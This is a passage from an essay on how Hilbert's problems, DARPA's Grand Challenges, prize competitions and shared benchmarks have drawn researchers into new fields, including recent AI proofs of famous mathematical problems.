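Hilbert's wording suggests that he expected a complete process to exist. To prove that none does, mathematicians needed an exact definition of a process, which they did not have in 1900. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in 1936, while working on Hilbert's later question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if a statement follows from given axioms. In 1944 the logician Emil Post wrote that the tenth problem "begs for an unsolvability proof", and his student Martin Davis set out to find one.

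Davis compared two ways of describing a set of numbers. A set is listable if a program can print its members one after another, perhaps without ever finishing. It is Diophantine if there is a polynomial P such that a number a belongs to the set exactly when

P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0

has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. The composite numbers are an example, because a is composite exactly when a − (x + 2)(y + 2) = 0 has a solution. Every Diophantine set is listable, since a program can search for solutions and print each a for which it finds one. Davis conjectured that the reverse also holds. If so, the tenth problem has a negative answer:

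1. Turing's work gives a listable set K whose membership no program can decide. It contains the code numbers of all the programs that eventually stop.
2. If every listable set is Diophantine, some polynomial P describes K.
3. Suppose that Hilbert's process exists. To find out whether a number a is in K, apply the process to P(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. (Hilbert allowed negative solutions too, but writing each unknown as a sum of four squares removes the difference.)
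4. The process would then decide membership of K, which contradicts the first step. So it can't exist.

The hard part was proving Davis's conjecture. By 1961 Davis, the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the mathematician Julia Robinson had shown that an equation can describe any listable set if unknowns may also appear as exponents, as in 2ˣ + y = z. Robinson had also shown that the exponents could be eliminated if someone found a single polynomial equation that makes one unknown grow roughly exponentially with another. In January 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, a 22-year-old in Leningrad, found such an equation using the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). Each is the sum of the two before it, and they grow by a factor of about 1.6 at each step. Matiyasevich showed that polynomial equations can link a number u to the Fibonacci number in position 2u, which completed the proof.

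The answer to Hilbert's question is "no", which probably surprised few logicians by 1970. They gained much more from the theorem that listable and Diophantine sets are the same. It connects the theory of computation to one of the oldest parts of number theory and implies, for instance, that some polynomial has exactly the prime numbers as its positive values. According to the Simons Foundation, mathematicians still actively study related questions about particular classes of equations.

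Hilbert could not have foreseen a theory of what computers can't do. Church and Turing founded that theory while answering a later question of his, not the tenth problem. The tenth problem gave the young field a famous target outside logic, and work on it produced a theorem that both logicians and number theorists valued.

### Did the list set the century's agenda?

Grattan-Guinness compared Hilbert's list with the mathematics being done in 1900 and found large gaps, although admirers sometimes credit Hilbert with setting the agenda for twentieth-century mathematics. The list contains little applied mathematics beyond the sixth problem, on the axioms of physics. There Hilbert mentioned probability only briefly and passed over electromagnetism, although a colleague at Göttingen had surveyed that subject a year earlier. No problem is devoted to numerical mathematics. Hilbert read Italian with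 difficulty and largely missed the achievements of the Italian geometers. He discussed Fermat's Last Theorem and the motion of three bodies under gravity in his introduction but left both off the list.

Grattan-Guinness excuses Hilbert for omitting matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic, because they were hardly recognised branches in 1900. Even a large German encyclopaedia of mathematics begun in the 1890s had little on them. From the 1920s they became popular and helped to solve several of Hilbert's problems. Even a very well-informed author can't list questions in fields that barely exist, which seriously limits anyone who hopes to start a new field with a list.

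Hilbert also left out functional analysis, which treats whole functions as members of a set, much as geometry treats points. This omission is stranger because the ideas were already circulating in the 1890s, and Hilbert himself worked intensively on problems closely linked to the field between 1903 and 1910. "Hilbert space" is now one of its basic terms.

Solutions to Hilbert's problems are weak evidence of the list's influence, because many of the problems were already attracting mathematicians. Bernhard Riemann had posed his hypothesis about prime numbers, part of the eighth problem, in 1859. Henri Poincaré, the other dominant mathematician of Hilbert's time, never explicitly took up any of the problems and didn't mention them in his 1908 survey of the future of mathematics. Yet in 1907 he and Paul Koebe independently proved a theorem that settles one case of the 22nd problem, a subject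 Poincaré had been working on since the 1880s.

Other problems on the list provide better evidence. Max Dehn, a student of Hilbert's, solved the third in 1900, before the full text was in print. The twelfth led to class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, despite Hilbert's mistakes. These cases fit the historian Jeremy Gray's argument in *The Hilbert Challenge* (2000), which connects the list's success with Hilbert's authority and the school around him at Göttingen. Many of the solvers whose lives Benjamin Yandell followed in *The Honors Class* (2002) had studied or worked at Göttingen.

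The Göttingen school's influence can't explain why Hilbert's problems became a speciality in the Soviet Union. Gelfond, Kolmogorov, Arnold, Matiyasevich and Bolibrukh all worked on them there, Bolibrukh nearly half a century after Hilbert's death. They had no need to please Hilbert or his students, so the prestige of a solution must have been some incentive in itself.

Hilbert's former student Otto Blumenthal judged that few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research. They were a personal selection, and Grattan-Guinness suspects that their glamour distorted priorities somewhat. The evidence supports an influence on parts of pure mathematics, especially number theory and foundations, but not on mathematics as a whole.

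Hilbert was also addressing people who were already mathematicians. He moved them between problems, and occasionally between specialities, but he didn't bring outsiders into a new field as Delbrück did. Paul Cohen was perhaps the closest to an outside recruit. He worked in analysis until he took up Hilbert's first problem, the continuum hypothesis, which belongs to set theory. It states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel had shown that it can't be disproved from the usual axioms, and in 1963 Cohen showed that it can't be proved from them either. He later turned to other parts of mathematics, but forcing, the method he had invented, became a standard tool in set theory.

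### Three later lists

In 2007 DARPA presented 23 "mathematical challenges", and in 2008 it invited researchers to apply for money to work on them. Some were extremely broad, such as developing a predictive mathematical theory of the brain or finding the fundamental laws of biology. Others, like settling the Riemann hypothesis, were as exact as any of Hilbert's problems.

DARPA's list has no counterpart to Yandell's book, and mathematicians don't refer to people as solvers of DARPA's challenges. The record suggests that the list partly described work already under way. The mathematician Edward Frenkel recounts in his memoir *Love and Math* (2013) how DARPA came to fund him and several colleagues to explore links between quantum physics and the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures joining number theory to other parts of mathematics. Their funding began several years before the list, which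 included "Geometric Langlands and quantum physics" as its seventeenth challenge. A mathematician who applied for money under that heading in 2008 may have been relabelling or continuing an existing project.

Vague wording can't fully explain the difference between DARPA's list and Hilbert's. Hilbert's sixth problem is about as vague as DARPA's challenge on biology, yet researchers have made progress on it for more than a century. They axiomatized classical mechanics in 1903, and Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma did the same for fluid dynamics in 2025. DARPA's exact challenges had a different weakness. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, was already the most famous open problem in mathematics, so listing it again gave nobody a new reason to work on it.

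Hilbert's standing probably mattered. Solving one of his problems impressed other mathematicians because he had chosen it, and a defence agency could offer grants but not that kind of approval. Yet the seven Millennium Prize problems also came from an organisation. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced them in Paris in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. They quickly became famous, perhaps because leading mathematicians helped to choose them and each problem already had a community of specialists.

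A surrounding school seems to matter most when a question is new. Hilbert could give the third problem to his student Dehn, and students at Göttingen could hear about the others from Hilbert himself. DARPA's programme managers usually leave after a few years and train no students. The Clay problems needed no school because people had been working on them for decades. DARPA's questions about the brain and biology might have opened a new field, but they had neither a school nor an established group of mathematicians. This explanation is only plausible, because there are so few lists to compare and DARPA's differed from Hilbert's in all three respects at once.

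The Clay prizes probably didn't draw many people into new fields either. *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) gives the Clay Mathematics Institute's reasons for setting the problems: to show the public that mathematics has an open frontier, to emphasise the value of working on the hardest questions, and to recognise historic achievements. These reasons don't include recruitment. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, built on a method Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982, and turned down the million dollars.

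The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences issued another list of 23 problems in 2021. Five years is too short to judge it, since Hilbert's tenth problem took seventy years to resolve.

### Hilbert's problems in December 2026

The Simons Foundation's survey sorts the problems as follows.

| Status in June 2026 | Problems | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 | The tenth: no general process exists |
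| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 | The sixth: several parts of physics now have axioms |
| Complicated | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 | The first: the usual axioms can't settle it |
| Too vague | 4 | Geometries in which a straight line is the shortest path |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 | The sixteenth: the shapes of curves, still unknown even for degree 8 |

The entry for the eighth problem is already out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, and it implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a smooth estimate by much more than √x. For x = 1,000,000, √x is 1,000 and the actual difference is about 130. Hilbert included other questions about primes in the same problem,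 so the proof doesn't settle all of it. Other entries may also be out of date, since AI systems solved a great many open problems that autumn.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces how quickly this happened. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In October it released 706 results at once, or 722 manuscripts by the count in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). One of these proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since unpacked the proof (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

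Alpöge's proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. By the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it with several checking programs. Five days after the announcement, researchers at Anthropic released a 76,000-line version. Mathematicians are still trying to understand how the proof works. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

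### Famous problems after the Riemann proof

Mathematicians have begun to argue about how this affects the appeal of such problems, but nobody yet knows whether students are choosing different subjects. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the news to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has gone, and that the other landmarks may be about to follow. He points out that mathematicians had built whole areas of number theory on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so the proof also confirms a large body of their work.

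The honours class is now harder to define. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give him the prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, notes that the rules predate AI. The institute maintains that its principles still hold and that they require a proof to be broadly accepted, which depends on understanding it as well as on its correctness. It expects this proof to be arduous to understand.

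Outsiders, on the other hand, can recognise success more easily than ever, because anyone with the software can check a proof written in Lean. This makes listed problems attractive to AI companies. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), written before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao observes that the industry's financial incentives reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. He argues that solving problems used to be a good stand-in for the other aims of mathematics, because people working on a hard problem also developed new techniques, formed communities around them, taught students and wrote textbooks. Once researchers or machines pursue only solutions, those benefits may no longer follow.

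If a machine had given Davis a correct but unreadable proof for the tenth problem in 1950, logicians would have had the answer twenty years earlier, but they might not have learnt that listable and Diophantine sets are the same, or had a group of people who understood why. Tao told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. Alpöge's proof may well contain new mathematics, but people still have to extract it.

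Some critics go further. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) argues that mathematicians care less about solutions than about solving problems. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede would reserve the word "proof" for arguments that give people understanding. That definition is too narrow, because the Riemann hypothesis is now as certain as any theorem, and results that were conditional on it are now unconditional. But they are right that many mathematicians are unhappy, and a discipline that depends on people's enthusiasm for hard problems has reason to worry about that.

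Tao's remedy is to give less prestige to whoever solves a problem first and more to those who explain, check and simplify proofs and work them into the standard theory. He suggests that mathematicians should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. If they follow his advice, future problem lists might also include proved theorems that still need explaining.

AI may affect small problems more than famous ones. In a controlled test that Tao describes, researchers gave four AI systems ten unpublished research-level problems from working mathematicians. For seven of the problems, expert referees judged at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Many newcomers started with problems of about this size, rather than with something like the Riemann hypothesis. If a recruiter picks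 an entry problem because it has a clear answer and needs only known methods, an AI system may now solve it before the recruits do.

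## Prize contests: the DARPA Grand Challenges

DARPA's races for driverless cars were inducement prizes, meaning that the agency announced the goal and the money in advance and paid only for success. A team succeeded if its car reached the end of the course in time, whereas anyone who took up DARPA's mathematical challenges had to decide what would count as a theory of the brain.

A prize of this kind can reach people its sponsor has never heard of, because entrants don't need the track record a grant application requires. A dean, a car company or a journalist can tell who has succeeded without understanding the technology, which helps teams find backers. The fixed date also brings everyone, including the press, to the same place at once.

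Entrants bear most of the cost of a prize contest. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 race, plus a $2 million prize. The 43 semi-finalist teams had more than 1,000 members, so an equal split of the prize would have given each member less than $2,000 for months of work, much of it in their own time. The rules also barred teams from charging their expenses to a government contract. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) gives a more extreme example, in which 26 teams spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight. Most entrants in such contests lose money, so something besides the prize must attract them.

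### From seven miles to six finishers

Congress wanted a third of the US military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and DARPA hoped a race would speed up their development. On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert to compete for $1 million. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 of the 142 miles before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Another reversed when it encountered sagebrush.

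DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said "It didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course," because the aim was to interest people in the subject, according to Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004). The next round of applications supports him, although this was a convenient claim to make after the race. DARPA received 195 applications for the 2005 race, up from 106, and 160 came from new teams. It had also doubled the prize, so publicity can't explain the whole increase.

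DARPA's staff watched the applicants' videos, visited 118 teams and invited 43 to a qualifying event. On 8 October 2005, 23 vehicles started a 132-mile course that ended with a steep mountain pass and a sheer drop on one side. Five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit, and 22 of the 23 went farther than any vehicle had in 2004. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The fourth car to finish came from employees of an insurance company near New Orleans, weeks after Hurricane Katrina. DARPA had wanted to reach people outside the usual defence programmes, and here it succeeded.

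DARPA moved the 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, to a disused air base in California, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other robots and human drivers. Carnegie Mellon won, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech. This contest was partly an ordinary funding programme, because DARPA had given 11 of the teams up to $1 million each in advance.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
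| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets |
| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, one of them over the limit | 6 |

### How Stanley drove

Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, had never considered building a self-driving car until he saw the results of the 2004 race, according to the magazine feature *Say Hello to Stanley*. But he was an expert on how robots can locate themselves with unreliable sensors, and he could apply that expertise to the race. Volkswagen supplied a car and engineers. Thrun's team treated the race as a software competition, since an ordinary off-road car could handle the terrain if steered properly.

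DARPA also made the task narrower than it looks. Two hours before the start, it gave each team a file of 2,935 points that defined the route, with a corridor width and a speed limit for each stretch. Thrun and his co-authors explain that the cars therefore did not need to plan a route. They had to find the road surface and avoid obstacles at speed.

Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, attribute most of the car's abilities to machine learning and probabilistic reasoning. Obstacle detection shows why these mattered. Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the software combined successive scans into a map. If two nearby points on the map have heights z₁ and z₂, the obvious rule is to report an obstacle when

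|z₁ − z₂| > δ,

where δ is the largest step the car can safely drive over. But a car on a rough track pitches up and down. If the software misjudges the pitch by half a degree, a patch of ground 20 metres away appears too high or too low by 20 × tan(0.5°), or about 17 centimetres. Two scans of the same flat road can then produce an imaginary rock, and the car swerves to avoid it.

Stanley's software allowed for this by treating each height as uncertain, with an error that grew with the time between the two scans. It reported an obstacle only when

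P(|z₁ − z₂| > δ) > α,

that is, when the probability of a real step exceeded a threshold α. Thrun's team didn't set the numbers by hand. Someone drove the car over safe ground, and a learning program adjusted the settings until the software accepted the ground that the wheels had just crossed.

The lasers could detect obstacles reliably only about 22 metres ahead, which limited Stanley to about 25 miles per hour. To go faster, the car also used a camera. The software took a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be clear, learned its colour, and looked for similar ground further away. It kept relearning as the surface and the light changed. If the camera showed clear road in the distance, the car could speed up. Otherwise, it slowed to a speed at which the lasers' range was enough.

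The team also had a complete but crude system driving in the desert by December 2004, ten months before the race. A separate group did nothing but test. Luck also helped, since Carnegie Mellon's faster car led for about 100 miles until engine trouble slowed it and Stanley passed. Stanley finished only 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon's other entry. The race showed that Stanford's methods worked, but it is weak evidence that they were better than Carnegie Mellon's.

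### An employer at the finish line

A contest recruits people quickly, but its entry problem is gone once someone wins. DARPA held its last driving race in 2007. By then several hundred people knew how to build a driverless car, but university departments had little use for most of them. The hypothetical researcher choosing her next four years would return to her old field in this situation.

Google hired Thrun in 2007 to work on its street photographs, and in January 2009 he started a driverless-car project there with engineers from several of the rival teams.

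| Person | In the contests | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sebastian Thrun | Led Stanford's team | Founded Google's project, now the company Waymo |
| Chris Urmson | Technical director at Carnegie Mellon | Led Google's project, then co-founded Aurora |
| Michael Montemerlo | Led Stanford's software | Joined Google |
| Anthony Levandowski | Built a driverless motorcycle | Joined Google, then co-founded the lorry company Otto |
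| Bryan Salesky | Led software for Carnegie Mellon's 2007 car | Joined Google, then co-founded Argo AI |
| David Hall | Led Team DAD | Sold laser sensors through his company, Velodyne |

Google's founders set the new team another pass-or-fail test, in which its cars had to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human help. The team finished in 2010.

The table contains only people who became well known, so it is a poor basis for estimating retention. In Defense Media Network's *Jump-starting Innovation*, the DARPA official Brian Pierce says that many leaders of self-driving car development competed in the challenges. This is true, but a recruiter wants to know what share of the competitors stayed in the field. With more than 1,000 semi-finalists in 2005 alone, that share could be small even if a large share of the leaders had competed.

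Research on self-driving vehicles predated the contests. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while its passengers worked the pedals. The races brought people such as Thrun into a small field and convinced companies that it was worth funding. DARPA told Congress in 2006 that people were citing the Grand Challenge in their graduate school applications, but it had an incentive to report such benefits because Congress would decide whether to renew its power to award prizes.

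The contest brought people into the field, but the employers with the most money chose what they worked on. DARPA wanted military vehicles, and the armed forces fell far short of Congress's goal for 2015. Looking back after ten years, DARPA (2014) named the information technology and car industries first among those driving the technology. Its military examples were modest, such as a driverless truck that Oshkosh Defense had developed for the Marine Corps. R&D World describes the present outcome as autonomous cars on the streets of Austin, San Francisco and Shanghai.

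### Rescue robots and software bugs

DARPA repeated the format in 2012 with its Robotics Challenge. After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, it wanted robots that could enter a damaged building and do simple jobs there. It paid some teams to build robots and lent Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid to others whose software did well in simulation. In the final, in June 2015, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Many robots fell over, but three teams completed all the tasks (not eight teams, as Defense Media Network reports), and a South Korean team won $2 million.

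Companies were again ready to buy teams and hire people from the contest. In December 2013 Google bought Boston Dynamics and Schaft, the Japanese team that won the preliminary trials that month. Schaft then damaged the contest by withdrawing from the final to work on a commercial product. Google's parent company later sold Boston Dynamics and closed Schaft. Toyota hired Gill Pratt, the DARPA manager who had run the contest, to lead a new research institute. Russ Tedrake, who had led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology team, joined him there. Both men stayed in robotics, but few customers wanted disaster-relief robots, and the best-funded work was on other uses.

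In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built software to find and repair security flaws in other software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final. The finalists came mostly from companies and universities that already worked on security. DARPA bore far more of the cost than it had in the desert races. Openwall (2024) reports that each of the seven teams received $2 million for reaching the final, and could use computing and commercial AI models there for free.

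In the final, the seven systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours on real programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. They found 54 (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, systems had found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. The finalists also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

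The contest seems to have changed the entrants' methods more than their questions. They were looking for security flaws before it and still are, but Andrew Carney, who ran it for DARPA, said that members of the community had gone "from AI skeptics to advocates and adopters". AI models also improved greatly in those two years, and many of the sceptics would surely have changed their minds without a contest.

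DARPA tried to make the results last by requiring prize-winners to publish their code, a condition it announced with the semi-final results (DARPA, 2024). But in March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues reported in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on the contest's cloud computers, which no longer existed. The winning system needed more than 20 of these computers. Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that system, built a framework to run it elsewhere and found 10 new bugs in eight projects.

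Some teams have kept going. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the small team Fuzzing Brain has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. But DARPA was still offering some money, with another $1.4 million set aside for finalists who used their systems on important software. By the time that scheme ended in March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It is too early to judge how many participants will stay in the field.

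### A century of ploughs and medals

Famous contests can't show what prizes usually achieve, for the same reason that famous fields can't show what founders should do. Brunt and colleagues studied a long series of mostly forgotten contests, the annual farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held from 1839 to 1939. The society generally announced a year ahead which machines it wanted, and its engineers tested the entries. Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, sorted them into 12 technologies and compared them with British patents.

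From 1856 to 1872 the Society awarded its prizes in a fixed rotation. One year they went to machines for tilling and draining land, the next to machines for growing and harvesting crops, and the third to machines for preparing crops and animal feed. The timing of prizes for ploughs therefore did not depend on how promising ploughs looked. If the Society had instead favoured technologies that inventors were already excited about, the prizes would seem to work even if they had no effect.

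Brunt and colleagues estimated how the number of entrants changed with the money and medals on offer. In their model, entry rises with money according to

ln(entrants) = γ × ln(money) + other terms,

and γ was about 0.1 over the whole century. Doubling the money therefore increased entry by about γ × ln 2, or 7 percent. One extra medal increased it by 12 percent. In the rotation years, an extra gold medal went with 144 percent more entrants, although this effect was not reliable in every version of the analysis, and the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole data set.

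The effect on patents was weaker. Over the full century, Brunt and colleagues found no effect that they could distinguish from zero. In the rotation years, an extra medal was associated with 8 percent more patents in the technology concerned, and doubling the prize money with less than 1 percent more. Inventors may have patented more of what they were already making because they were about to show it in public. The cash averaged only about a third of the price of a single winning machine, so it can't have been the main attraction. A medal was good advertising because people who couldn't judge the work could take the medal, like a place on Hilbert's list, as a sign that the work was good.

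Brunt and colleagues also checked whether the prizes merely moved inventors from one technology to another. They considered this a potential flaw, because the total amount of invention might not have risen, but it is exactly what a recruiter wants. They found no significant effect on the odds that a repeat entrant would switch, and they concluded in the working paper that redirection of existing work can't explain the extra patents. In the abstract of the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they say more cautiously that redirection explains the increase "only partly". Either way, the prizes attracted entrants but did not clearly move experienced inventors into the chosen subjects.

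The prizes of another society, the Royal Society of Arts, seem to have missed the best inventors. *Prestige and Profit* matches several thousand of these prizes, from 1750 to 1850, with patent records and biographies. Inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it and ignored the prizes. At first they couldn't have both a prize and a patent, though the agricultural society allowed this. A recruiter who makes entrants give up something valuable, such as the right to publish or to own their code, may mainly attract people for whom those rights are worth little.

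### Prizes for work already done

Most scientific prizes reward past work. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 of these prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the ten years before the prize but had no prize themselves.

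For each year after the prize they calculated

Δ = ln(Y) − ln(Y′),

where Y is, say, the number of newcomers to the prizewinning topic and Y′ is the average for its five matches. Ten years on, Δ for newcomers was 0.313. Since e^0.313 is 1.367, the prizewinning topics were attracting about 37 percent more newcomers than their matches. Nearly half of these were publishing for the first time. The topics also had 40 percent more papers, 47 percent more of the discipline's most cited scientists, and 55 percent more scientists who continued to publish on the topic.

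The last figure is the closest to a measure of retention, but it is a count of people, so it can rise because more arrive or because fewer leave. It rose by more than the number of newcomers, which suggests that at least some scientists stayed who would otherwise have left.

Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused the growth. A committee may honour the pioneer of a topic that had an exciting result in the past year, and newcomers who would have come anyway then arrive over the next few years. Matching on past growth can't remove this problem, because the excitement hasn't yet affected the numbers of papers and people. Jin and colleagues found faster growth after prizes for recent work, which we would expect if prizes attract attention to fresh topics, but also if committees are good at spotting topics that are about to grow. They had no equivalent of the agricultural society's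 rotation to separate the two explanations. More money doesn't seem to explain the growth, since among topics funded by the National Institutes of Health, that funding stayed about level after the prize.

Even if these prizes for past work do cause growth, the result may not apply to inducement prizes such as DARPA's. A committee that honours past work picks a topic where someone has already succeeded, while DARPA picked a problem that every team failed to solve in 2004.

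### Engineering for the test

Researchers often complain that contests reward engineering for the test, and the AI Cyber Challenge gives them some good evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried standard methods on the contest's 63 planted flaws in laboratory conditions. Ordinary fuzzing, which bombards a program with altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of them, and a simple AI agent, shown how to trigger each flaw, repaired 31. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that applied these methods reliably would have come in the top three. The systems that came second and third had stopped working long before the contest ended, and one of the finalists with the widest range of techniques came fifth because of breakdowns. Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the scores which teams had the better ideas.

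The desert race had the same weakness. Carnegie Mellon had a roomful of people ready to edit the route by hand as soon as DARPA released it, a sensible strategy for the race but of little use for everyday driving. The 2007 course had moving traffic but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

Still, much of what the teams built for the races was useful in cities. Google's engineers continued to treat every sensor reading as uncertain, and to put a whole system on the road early and fix whatever failed. They also used the rotating laser sensor that David Hall had built for Team DAD in 2005, which measured distances in every direction at once with 64 lasers. Five of the six finishers in 2007 carried one. Team DAD had stopped after 26 miles in the 2005 race and placed twelfth, and Hall won no prize money for the sensor. But the other teams could see it at the race, and DARPA had required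 every team to publish a technical paper.

A sponsor who wants a reliable machine may see engineering for the test as an advantage. DARPA said it wanted whole systems that worked at realistic speeds, because researchers had studied the components separately for years. Engineering for the test is a more serious problem when the question is scientific, since a team can make a machine pass a test without learning why it works.

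Google and its successor Waymo spent another 13 years and billions of dollars getting from the air base to a public taxi service without drivers. Much of the remaining difficulty was recognising what the sensors detected, such as a child about to step off the kerb. For that, engineers relied heavily on neural networks trained on labelled images, a technology that other researchers had developed by competing on shared datasets.

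## Shared benchmarks: speech recognition and ImageNet

Researchers who taught computers to recognise objects in photographs needed only a computer to compete and could test a new idea overnight, whereas teams in DARPA's desert races needed a vehicle and had one attempt a year. The researchers used benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a scoring rule for ranking rival methods. DARPA had made benchmarks normal practice in speech research in the late 1980s, and most of machine learning had adopted them by the 2010s.

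### How the common task method works

The common task method organises research around a shared dataset, a hidden test set and an automatic score. A typical contest has six steps:

1. The organisers choose a task in which every example has a right answer, such as naming the object in a photograph.
2. They collect examples and get people to label them.
3. They publish most of the labelled examples as a training set, which entrants may use however they like.
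4. They publish the remaining examples, the test set, without the answers.
5. Entrants run their programs on the test set and send in their guesses, which a computer compares with the hidden answers.
6. The organisers publish a ranking, and the leading entrants explain their methods.

Suppose the test set has N examples, and a program f gives the answer f(xᵢ) to example xᵢ, whose right answer is yᵢ. In the simplest scoring rule,

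error(f) = (1/N) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A program can get a perfect score on its training examples by memorising them, so the organisers need examples it has never met. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when the test error is a good estimate of how often the program would fail on new examples. Entrants must not have used the test set to build the program, the examples must be independent draws from one source, and there must be enough of them. If the true error rate is e, the typical chance variation is √(e(1 − e)/N). For an error rate of 16 percent, that is about 3.7 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.1 with 100,000.

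A benchmark makes a field easier to enter because newcomers can download the data instead of building a laboratory, and they soon find out whether an idea works. People outside the speciality can also understand their results. In AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the sociologist Bernard Koch says that perhaps five graduate students can evaluate a given paper in detail, while a benchmark score makes its contribution clear to everyone else.

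### DARPA tests its speech researchers

Early AI research had generous funding and hardly any tests. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace its history using archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers. From the 1960s, DARPA gave a few leading laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work and, according to a history DARPA commissioned, relied partly on the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

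Speech and translation researchers lost their funders' trust early. In 1966 a committee under Bell Labs executive John Pierce advised the US government that machine translation research was unlikely to produce useful results. Three years later Pierce compared speech recognition's appeal to investors with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) describe a ten-year gap in DARPA's funding for such research after the mid-1970s. Testing was not yet an obvious way to regain funders' trust. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) recall that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s.

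In 1985 the DARPA manager Allen Sears proposed that teams compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard. The most accurate team would get the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987, between Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN.

Carnegie Mellon's system used hand-written rules. BBN's used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each producing various sounds with probabilities that the program learns from recordings. Given a sound A, the program looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

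P(A | W) × P(W).

The first factor measures how well those words account for the sound, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say them. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but linguists who cared about theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

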